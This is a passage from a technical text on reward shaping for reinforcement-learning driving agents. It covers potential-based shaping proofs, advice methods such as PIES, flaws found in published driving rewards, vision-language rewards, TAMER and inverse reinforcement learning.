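Both returns in the last column are lower than with the task reward alone by exactly 9, the potential of cell 3. Ng and colleagues proved that this always happens when F has the potential-based form, and that the shaped and original tasks then have the same optimal policies.

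The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal Q-values of the original task satisfy:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s', a') ]

E is the average over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward r + F. The quantity Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so the shaped Q-value must be the original Q-value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the subtraction cannot change which action is best. (Without discounting, when γ = 1, the proof also needs every policy to reach an end state eventually.)

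Klassen adds that the same subtraction holds for the Q-values of any policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.5 short in the original. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

The zero potential at the goal is easy to overlook. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that when an episode ends, the last potential stays in the sum unless the designer removes it, for example by setting it to zero. For a car, the important case is a crash, which usually ends the episode too. If a stalled lorry blocks cell 4, the car in cell 3 can wait forever, which is worth 0, or drive into the lorry, which is worth −10. If the designer gives cell 4 its usual potential of 12, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 per step, or −9 in total,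 while crashing is worth −10 + 0.9 × 12 − 9 = −8.2, so the shaped car prefers to crash. With a potential of 0 for the crash state, crashing is worth −19, and the original gap of 10 is back. Distance travelled is an obvious potential for a driving task, and it leads to this mistake unless the designer sets the crash state to zero separately.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except the positive linear transformations familiar from utility theory, may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

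Some bonuses that are not potential-based are also harmless. In the road example, a forward bonus of 2 does no harm because finishing is then worth 12 and shuttling only 9.5. The bonus becomes harmful above about 2.7, but the designer can only calculate that limit by knowing the goal reward, the discount factor and the fact that the car can shuttle. A designer can add a potential-based bonus without first working out what the agent might do with it. Harutyunyan and colleagues accordingly describe this form as necessary "given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics".

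### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows almost any Φ, but most choices are useless. The shaped Q-values suggest setting Φ(s) to the optimal return from s, because the best action in every state then has a shaped Q-value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. On the road, the optimal return is 10 from cell 3, 9 from cell 2 and 8.1 from cell 1. With these potentials, moving forward from cell 2 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and moving back gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The car can tell which move is better from the next reward alone, without waiting for the goal reward to propagate back.

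A designer who knew the optimal returns would not need to train anything, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate. Klassen describes two grid worlds in which Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates. In one, the agent had to cross a square grid from corner to corner, and each step gave a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so a step towards the goal made about 0.8 cells of progress on average. Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −22.5 for a cell 18 moves away. They also tried half that potential, which is a poor estimate of the true returns. Both versions made learning faster than it was without shaping.

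In the other grid world, the agent had to collect four flags in a fixed order before going to the goal, much as a car follows waypoints along a route. The potential here was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This crude version helped, as did a more finely tuned one. These are small tasks with an obvious direction of progress, and in traffic the shortest way forward is often the wrong one. A designer who cannot write down a good potential can also build one from demonstrations.

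### A head start in the Q-table

For a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping turns out to be a roundabout way of choosing the starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners. One starts with a table Q and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The shaped learner corrects its first entry in proportion to the error

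r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The other learner's error is

r + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are the same number, so if both learners have the same experience, their tables change by the same amount at the first step and, by induction, at every later step. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any exploration rule that depends only on differences between Q-values therefore gives both learners the same action probabilities. Such rules include greedy choice, ε-greedy and softmax, which picks highly rated actions more often. For tables, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping rewards and setting the starting values instead. He thinks shaping may still help when the states are continuous, because a designer can use any function as a potential, including one that the learner's representation could not express.

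The equivalence makes it fairly clear that shaping can teach a car to avoid a dangerous state before it has ever crashed there. On the three-lane highway, the potential might be −40 for any state with a short gap and 0 for the rest. Suppose the car stays in its lane and the gap shrinks from medium to short, but nothing bad happens. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for "stay" in the earlier state falls from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × (−40) = −18, so the greedy choice there is then to change lanes. A plain Q-learner whose table starts at zero would learn nothing from the same drive.

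This protection is incomplete because when the car first arrives in the short-gap state, all three of its actions have the same starting value, including the one that causes the collision. A potential over states can discourage the car from entering a dangerous situation, but it contains no information about which action would get the car out.

A potential, like any other initialisation, does not change the chance that a random exploratory action in a dangerous state is fatal. It can therefore reduce the 2.4 crashes an hour in the earlier highway calculation only by making dangerous states rarer.

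Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a task reward that undervalues safety. Suppose a risky overtaking manoeuvre adds 2 to the return but causes a crash 1% of the time, and the task reward subtracts 100 for a crash. The expected penalty is 1, so overtaking is optimal. Even if the designer gives the overtaking lane a potential of −1,000, a learner that explores enough will still end up overtaking, because the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer has to change the objective instead, here by raising the crash penalty above 200. Invariance is only desirable if the original reward is right, which is doubtful for many hand-written driving rewards.

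### Potentials for actions

To warn the car about a particular action, the potential has to depend on the action as well as the state. Behboudian and colleagues credit this extension to Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003). The shaping reward becomes

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The shaped Q-value is now the original minus Φ(s, a). Because this amount differs from action to action, it can change their order, and the agent has to add it back by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

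An agent that doesn't add the potentials back when choosing an action can crash even if the advice is perfect. Suppose the true Q-values in the short-gap state are −100 for staying in lane and 0 for moving left or right, and a teacher sets the potentials to the same values. The shaped Q-values are then all 0, so an agent that acts on them directly is indifferent between crashing and not crashing. Adding the potentials back restores the values −100, 0 and 0. It also gives the agent these values on its first visit, when its own table is still empty, which a potential over states could not do.

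### Turning any advice into a potential

Few teachers think in terms of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets the action's potential to 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0 (ignoring discounting), so the action gets no encouragement. The expert would rather specify the bonus directly, such as "+1 for keeping a safe distance", and still be sure that the best policy stays the same.

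Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, tries to find the potential that produces a given bonus. Let A(s, a) be the teacher's bonus. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second table Φ by the same kind of update, with −A as the reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) ]

β is a learning rate. Once Φ has settled, the bracket averages zero, which means that γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent now receives the teacher's bonus in the form of a difference in potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones only by the initial potential. If Φ starts at zero, there would be nothing to add back.

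One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this bonus directly got worse over time because it found a loop and stopped pursuing the goal, as the cyclist had. An agent that received the same advice through learned potentials learned considerably faster than one without any advice.

Their method also did best on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Adding the bonus directly did less damage here, because the aim is to keep going as long as possible and a loop serves that aim. However, the bonus rewarded pushing the cart towards the side where the pole leaned, so a perfectly upright pole earned no bonus. A driving bonus for steering back towards the centre of the lane would have the same flaw, since the car would have to drift off centre to earn it.

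Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed that the guarantee was false. The potentials along a drive cancel except for the one at the moment the agent chooses its action, and by then Φ, which was zero at the start of training, no longer is. The shaped Q-values are therefore off by an amount that differs between actions and keeps changing. This problem arises when potentials both change over time and depend on the action. Devlin and Kudenko had derived the guarantee in 2012 for changing potentials that depend only on the state, where the error is the same for every action.

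The method's two goals conflict. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the teacher's bonus on average, and the agent acts on the shaped Q-values as they stand, it maximises the task reward plus the bonus. On the five-cell road, a bonus of 3 for forward moves would again make the car shuttle forever. This problem didn't appear in the original experiments because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a four-cell grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. It failed to converge to the best policy, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5.

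The obvious correction, adding the current potential back before choosing an action, restored the best policy under bad advice but made learning with good advice slower than learning with none. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the agent learns Φ from the negative of the bonus, so Φ keeps falling for the actions the teacher recommends. The value the agent adds back is therefore lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference penalizes those actions.

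Their remedy is policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and learns Φ separately, as before. It then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ accumulates the negative of the bonus, subtracting it favours the actions that the teacher would reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. In the tests, PIES found the best policy despite the bad expert, and with good advice it learned faster than a learner without advice on the 20-by-20 grid and the pole. The gain was small on the four-cell grid, because the learner without advice also needed only a few episodes.

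PIES resembles Rosenstein and Barto's blend of supervisor and learner, in that a fading weight controls how much the guidance affects behaviour. Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, and on the four-cell grid the best values were 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot choose C in advance, a weakness PIES shares with any fixed schedule. For a car, safety advice would also expire on schedule, whether or not the learner had learned to avoid what the advice was preventing.

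### Shaping an estimate of risk

Potentials can also help a program learn to predict crashes, which is hard because crashes are rare. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated traffic to create situations that a self-driving system fails to handle but could physically have survived. This requires a running estimate, between 0 and 1, of the self-driving car's risk. A neural network learns the estimate by temporal differences, with a signal of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

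Most training steps contain no collision, so Ruan and colleagues add a potential of κ/d, where d is the distance to the nearest hostile vehicle and κ is a scaling factor. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, when that distance falls from 20 metres to 10, the shaping term immediately adds 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.04 to the training target, whether or not a collision follows.

The network learns the risk minus the potential, and Ruan and colleagues add κ/d back when they use the estimate. This subtraction matters more here than the theorem about optimal policies, because the network only evaluates states and chooses no actions.

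The subtraction is exact only if the network can represent the result, and this network can't output values below 0. If the true risk at 10 metres is 0.02, the network should learn 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, but it can only go as low as 0, and adding the potential back gives 0.1. The estimate can therefore never fall below κ/d, however harmless the nearby vehicle is. Some overestimation may be tolerable in a tool that searches for dangerous situations, but it would be a more serious problem if the estimate were used to determine whether a car could safely pass a parked van.

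*ScenePilot* raised collision rates in its generated scenarios by 6.2 percentage points, and driving policies that trained further on these scenarios crashed less often. Both results come from the whole system, including its limits on physically impossible manoeuvres, so they provide little evidence of how much the potential contributed.

### Why learning can still be slower

The theorem describes only what an agent would prefer after it has learned everything. A potential can still make learning take longer, and Wiewiora's equivalence explains why. Starting values have a large effect on how quickly an agent first finds a goal. Wiewiora cites results that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when starting values are below the true ones, but grows only polynomially in deterministic tasks with optimistic starting values. When starting values are optimistic,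 each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent tries others, whereas when they are too low, the first action it tries turns out better than estimated and the agent keeps repeating it.

Even adding a constant to the potential can make this difference. On the road, with a potential of 3 × cell number, a car that waits in cell 3 receives −0.9 per step. Its table entry for waiting drops below the entries for untried actions, and the car soon tries something else. Subtracting 30 from the potential of every cell except the goal leaves the differences between those cells unchanged, and finishing still beats waiting by 10. But cell 3 now has a potential of −21, so the car receives 0.9 × (−21) + 21 = 2.1 per step for waiting. If its table starts at zero, the car learns to prefer waiting and keeps doing it until a random action moves it.

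Learning quickly conflicts with exploring safely. Optimistic starting values lead the learner to try every action it has not yet tried, and on a highway some of those actions are fatal. Low potentials around states that seem dangerous keep a greedy learner away from them, but also make it less likely to discover that some of those states are safe. A designer who sets potentials cautiously should therefore expect longer training.

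Recent experiments confirm that the choice of potential can determine whether shaping helps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained a backup policy that took control whenever the main policy proposed an action that looked too risky. In one of their grid worlds, whether the agent was breaking the safety rule depended on its recent history, so a 22-state machine tracked how close the agent was to a violation. To speed up the backup policy's learning, they shaped its cost with potentials over the machine's states. The first potential, which increased as the machine got closer to a violation, slightly destabilised learning, and the system settled on a suboptimal policy.

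Goodall and Belardinelli also tried this potential on a simpler method, Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations. The result was worse, because the learner collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. They attribute the collapse to the penalty method's sensitivity, since small shifts in the cost can upset the balance between safety and the task. A second potential, the number of steps the machine needs to return to its starting state, improved stability in the first system and both safety and reward in Q-learning.

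The successful potential does not fully meet the theorem's conditions, however. Goodall and Belardinelli assign an infinite potential to violating states, but the theorem requires a finite one, and zero if the episode ends there. As written, the infinite value amounts to an additional penalty for violations. The discounting in the shaping term may also differ from the backup policy's, because that policy treats a late violation as seriously as an early one. If so, the potentials don't cancel in either version, and the theorem never guaranteed that the backup policy's optimum would stay the same. The evidence comes from a single grid world, but it is a useful warning to anyone who assumes that adding a potential to a safety cost can do no harm.

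## What driving rewards contain, and what human praise and blame add

Designers of driving rewards usually train the agent on a sum of several terms with hand-picked weights, and seldom use potentials. Delavari and colleagues reviewed CARLA studies and found that the most common terms are a penalty for collisions, a reward for holding a target speed, and a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane. They sort the terms by purpose (such as safety, efficiency or comfort) and by density. The agent receives a dense term at almost every step and a sparse one only at rare events, such as a crash.

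A designer also needs to know whether a term measures what people want from a drive or only hints at how to drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give a simple rule for telling these apart. A reward should measure outcomes, and a term that pays for a particular way of achieving them is shaping, whether or not the designer calls it that. Applied to the main driving terms, the rule gives roughly this result:

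| Term | What the car gains or loses | Goal or shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Penalty for hitting anything | Goal |
| Arrival | Reward for reaching the destination | Goal |
| Progress | Reward for getting closer to the destination | Partly a goal |
| Speed | Reward for matching a target speed | Mostly shaping |
| Lane position, heading | Penalty for being off-centre or pointing the wrong way | Shaping |
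| Time to collision | Penalty when a crash is imminent | Mostly shaping |
| Comfort | Penalty for jerks and abrupt steering | Goal if it tracks what passengers feel |

Delavari and colleagues list lane position under safety, though a car loses reward when it moves over to give a cyclist more room, and passengers don't travel for the sake of being in the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues cite a racing agent whose designers blamed its poor racing lines partly on a reward for staying near the centre of the track.

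Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and path. Delavari and colleagues cite only two studies that penalise a short time to collision. A near miss injures no one, so the penalty is mostly shaping, but it has the advantage of coming before a crash. It may also capture part of a real goal, because late braking frightens passengers even when it turns out to be safe, as Knox and colleagues point out.

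Progress is harder to classify. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding the car for the share of the route it has covered, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Under this reward, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

A reward for speed often amounts to a reward for distance, because a slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to cover the same distance. One reviewed design gives 1 point per km/h every tenth of a second, so a kilometre earns 36,000 points at any speed within the limit. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is 100 points, which the car earns back in less than three metres.

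### The parked-car test

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 for a collision. Staying parked earns 0. Driving 12 km and then crashing earns 12 − 10 = 2, so it scores higher than staying parked, although almost anyone would rank it lower. Any drive longer than 10 km that ends in a crash also scores above 0.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, nine of which allowed the calculation. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine papers, the crash scored higher. Four of their estimates, without discounting, look like this:

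| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving from camera images | −100 or −50 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | −10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | −10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection with a clear view | −10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(One of the seven failures comes from a racing game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.)

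Although arriving safely scores best in every row of this test, the reward can still lead an agent that can drive safely to risk a crash, because the weights also determine how the agent trades speed against risk. With 1 point per kilometre and −10 per collision, a driver who covers 100 km in an hour and then crashes scores 90, while a careful driver who covers 60 km in the same hour scores 60. An agent trained on this reward would learn the faster, riskier style.

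How large the penalty should be depends on how many crashes people would accept. For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return. At the intersection, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings for each crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward a policy that crashes every 110 metres scores as well as one that never moves.

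Under the stricter of the two rewards, driving scores the same as staying at home at about one crash per kilometre. (Knox and colleagues report a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only the latter produces their result.) By their estimate, that crash rate is still 2,000 times the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who would therefore crash about once every 2,000 km. At 1 point per kilometre, the collision penalty would have to exceed 2,000 points before even those drivers scored worse than staying at home.

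The two rewards that passed are also the only two of the ten that Knox and colleagues confidently judge to be free of shaping. Both penalize elapsed time instead of rewarding movement, so the car can't accumulate reward that offsets the penalty for a crash. Nine papers are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear enough that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Undeclared shaping

The parked-car comparison and the break-even calculation are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Two others also identify definite flaws: shaping without a guarantee that it is harmless, and loopholes that a trained policy exploits. The remaining four are warnings that a reward may omit something people care about, count the same outcome twice, or have been designed by trial and error, or that a paper may not describe the task fully enough for anyone to check the reward.

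They judge that 13 of the 19 papers clearly use shaping and that another two arguably do. They studied eight of the 13 closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

Trial and error was even more common. Eight research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads used for the tuning. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward already favours the one it was tuned with. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a shaping reward that the designer declares separately, since that changes how the policy learns and not the task.

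They suggest expressing every term in money instead of using hand-picked weights. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, saving a passenger one dollar's worth of time would justify an added risk of death of at most about one in 12 million. Most designers would probably be uncomfortable writing down such a number, but a hand-picked collision weight also implies one.

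### The case for dense rewards

Designers use dense reward terms because agents may learn very little without them. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents in CARLA with 11 earlier reward designs and one of their own. One design gave −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent trained with it covered an average of 1.5 metres in test drives and completed no routes.

This reward passes the parked-car test, because parking scores 0 and crashing scores −1. However, arriving safely also scores 0, so the agent had no reason to move. The result is better evidence that a reward needs a goal than that it needs to be dense. Adding a reward for arrival would give the agent a goal, but random exploration can still take a very long time to find an exit even once.

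Knox and colleagues also concede that if the collision penalty is realistic, an agent early in training may correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and stop moving. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second option is effectively dense shaping, but it is temporary, so the agent ends up training on the true reward. It suits a simulator much better than a road, because the penalty would be lowest early in training, when the car crashes most.

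Their argument therefore allows dense rewards, but it requires the designer to write down the true reward separately and report how well the trained policy does on it. This seems right, and it takes very little work. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a policy crashes because it didn't learn its reward well or because the reward itself was bad.

### A reward from a vision-language model

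Hand-written terms also miss distinctions that are obvious to a person, such as whether a pedestrian is standing on the pavement or stepping off it. Huang and colleagues get their reward from models trained on images and text. One of these, CLIP, measures how well an image matches a sentence. At each step, it compares a top-down image of the traffic with "The road is clear with no car accidents" and with a sentence describing a collision. The safety score is half the first similarity minus half the second.

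This score carries little information about pedestrians, so a fast object detector also scans the front-camera images for people, cyclists, motorcycles and animals. When it finds one, a larger vision-language model processes several recent frames and describes the risk in words, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. CLIP then compares the camera image with that description in the same way, and the system adds the result to the score.

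The total score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, sets a target speed as a fraction of the maximum. At a score of 0.5, the target is half the maximum speed. If a pedestrian appears and the score drops to 0.3, a car still at half speed is off target by 0.2 and receives a speed factor of 0.8. Huang and colleagues multiply this factor by others for lane position, heading and stability, rather than adding them, so that a good speed cannot make up for leaving the lane. All the models run only during training.

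By the rule of Knox and colleagues, nearly all of this reward is shaping. Huang and colleagues ordinarily add a large collision penalty, but they also trained the agent without the penalty to see whether it would still learn to avoid crashes. In that case, the reward fails the parked-car test. If the safety score stays at 0.5, a parked car that is straight in its lane earns 0.5 per step, and a perfect driver earns 1. An episode ends after 90 seconds without movement, so a car that drives perfectly for a little over 45 seconds and then crashes scores more than one that stays parked.

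In ordinary training, the new reward did well on some measures and not on others:

| Test on ten routes in the training town (Huang and colleagues) | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| Earlier CLIP reward with fixed sentences | 40% | 0.10 | 10.09 |
| Hand-weighted sum of terms | 50% | 0.50 | 16.04 |

Each figure averages three training runs. With ten routes per run, the lead over the hand-weighted reward is 17 successes to 15. The low mean collision speed of 1.75 is also uncertain. Its standard deviation is 3.02, which is possible only if two runs were close to zero and the third was a little above 5. When Huang and colleagues computed the pedestrian part of the reward from the top-down image instead of the camera, success fell to 43%, and without the detector's filter it fell to 30%, but they trained each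 variant only once.

The test without a collision penalty still discouraged crashes, because hitting a vehicle ended the episode and every later step would have earned between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash could therefore lose the agent up to 100 points of future reward. The earlier CLIP reward did better on vehicle collisions, with crashes in 17% of recent episodes at the end of training, compared with 23%.

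Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are a cleaner test, because they carried no penalty and didn't end the episode. The DriveVLM-RL agent hit 476 people during training, compared with 608 for the earlier CLIP reward and 556 for a hand-written one. At the end of training, it still hit at least one person in 27% of recent episodes, and the totals varied widely between runs. The language models seem to provide some useful information about risk, but the agent was still far from learning to avoid people without a penalty.

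The agent trained with this reward also generalized poorly. In four towns it had never seen, its average success rate was 5.8%, compared with 14.3% for the agent trained with the hand-written reward, although its collisions there were the slowest of the three agents compared.

### Paying for progress only when the plan is safe

Multiplication prevents one kind of trade-off, and a condition can prevent another. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, trained a system that plans the next four seconds of driving from camera images. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real drives that scores each plan from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. In one stage of training, the reward was

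R + λ g p(2 − p)

where R is the benchmark score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, p is progress on the same scale, and λ is the weight of the bonus. The gate g equals 1 if the plan causes no collision, stays on the road, keeps an adequate time to collision and is comfortable, and otherwise 0. With λ = 1, a compliant plan with p = 0.5 gains 0.75. A plan with full progress that leaves the road gains nothing.

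Ma and colleagues tested the bonus by continuing training from the same checkpoint with different values of λ and scoring each version on the original benchmark. The score was 88.738 without the bonus, 88.840 with λ = 1, and 88.720 with λ = 2. The largest gain was about 0.1 points out of 100. When they compared two complete versions of their system, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.336 to 0.410, so a gain of this size could easily be chance.

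Subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and for leaving the road did not make the plans safer on average. In one version, the number of scenes with a collision fault fell from 204 to 201, while the number with a road departure rose from 497 to 522. One likely reason is that the benchmark score already drops sharply for both faults, so the penalty was redundant. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so these results don't measure how the planner would perform in traffic that reacts to it.

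### A person who praises and blames

A trainer shaped the behavior of Skinner's rat by watching it and rewarding it on the spot. Two of the critics of driving rewards, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had earlier studied this other kind of shaping. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) presented their TAMER method, in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance with two keys.

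TAMER treats a human trainer's signals of praise and blame as examples for supervised learning. The agent may act several more times in the fraction of a second a person takes to react, so the program divides each signal among the recent actions according to how likely each one was to have prompted it. It then learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

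This differs from adding the signal to the task reward, because TAMER doesn't add up future approval. The trainer has already considered where each move leads, so the agent doesn't need to. On the five-cell road, suppose a trainer gives 3 points for each move towards the goal and nothing for moving back. An agent that adds these points to its task reward learns to shuttle back and forth, as it did with the forward bonus. A TAMER agent compares 3 with 0 in every cell and drives straight to the goal.

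The drawback is that a TAMER agent depends on the trainer's judgement. If the trainer approves of following too closely, there is no task reward to correct the mistake. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiments, people using TAMER trained agents to clear around 65 lines per game by the third game, when most of the other methods had barely begun to learn. Some of those methods eventually cleared many thousands of lines, but only after hundreds or thousands of games.

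Knox and Stone later compared ways of combining the trainer's approval with a task reward, and found that using Ĥ to influence the agent's choice of action generally worked better than adding it to the reward. PIES, a method from Behboudian and colleagues, keeps advice out of the reward for much the same reason.

### What people mean by a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied how people give rewards when nobody tells them how. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake. The robot used ordinary Q-learning, and the teachers could send it any reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also attach a reward to a particular object, but the robot treated every reward the same way.

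Many teachers rewarded objects that the robot had not used yet. They meant the reward as a suggestion about what to do next, but Q-learning credited it to what the robot had just done. A trainer in a car could easily make the same mistake by sending praise as the exit comes into view, hoping the car will move right. The learner would credit that praise to staying in the middle lane.

The teachers also gave more praise than blame, with about 70% of rewards positive on average. This is a problem for an agent that adds up rewards. If every signal is +1 or −1 and 70% are positive, the average is 0.4. With a signal at each step and γ = 0.99, a lesson that never ends is worth 0.4/0.01 = 40, so the agent may do better by prolonging the lesson than by finishing a task with a reward of 10. Teachers also changed their approach as they formed an idea of how the robot learned, so the same action could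 earn different rewards at different times, which an ordinary reward function doesn't allow.

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving people a separate way to direct the robot's attention to an object before it acted. With this option, teachers needed about half as many trials, and the robot had roughly a third fewer disasters, such as putting the wrong thing in the oven. The guidance probably helped because it came before the mistake. In another version, the robot responded to blame by undoing its last action when it could, as many people expected. A car can sometimes undo a drift out of its lane, but not a collision.

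## Apprenticeship learning: inferring a reward from demonstrated driving

Apprenticeship learning only requires a person to drive, whereas hand-written rewards, praise and blame require someone to put a value on driving. The learner infers a reward that would explain the recorded drives, then trains on it. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a reward.

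Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their example because people do it well but can't say how they make the trade-offs. A driver on a highway balances speed against following distance, keeps away from the kerb and pedestrians, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng write that they can drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to these aims. In their experience, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. The driving researchers reviewed by Knox and colleagues were still doing this 17 years later.

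Instead of inferring a reward, the learner could copy the driver's action in each state, which is called behaviour cloning. Replaying the driver's whole path would fail because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng expected a reward to carry over better to new traffic because it describes what the driver is trying to achieve.

### Matching what the driver accumulates

Let φ(s) be a list of k features of a state, each between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car has just collided, and another might be 1 when it is in the right lane. Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features:

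R(s) = w·φ(s)

The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Each entry of μ(π) is a feature expectation, the average discounted total of one feature under the policy π. If γ = 0.9 and the car always stays in the right lane, the entry for that lane is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

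|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1. The driver's true weights satisfy this condition, so the learner's return is within ε of the expert's under the true reward, even if the learner never discovers what that reward is.

This result limits the difference in returns much more tightly than the difference in crashes. Suppose the two features are collisions and time in the right lane, and the feature expectations are (0.2, 8.0) for the expert and (0.3, 7.5) for the learner. The distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51, so the returns differ by at most 0.51 whatever the weights are. Yet the learner's expected discounted collisions are 50% higher than the expert's. A learner at (0.71, 8.0) is about the same distance from the expert and has more than three times the expert's expected discounted collisions.

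The problem remains even with nearly all the weight on collisions. With w = (−0.99, 0.01), the expert's return is −0.118 and the learner's is −0.222, which is almost twice as bad, but the gap is only about 0.1, well inside the bound. The guarantee limits an absolute difference, and collisions are rare enough that a large relative increase adds little to that difference. To guarantee at most 10% more collisions than this expert, a designer would need ε = 0.02.

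### Two ways to search for the policy

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding a policy that matches the expert. The max-margin version works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

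Step 2 uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the expert is one group and the learner's policies are the other.

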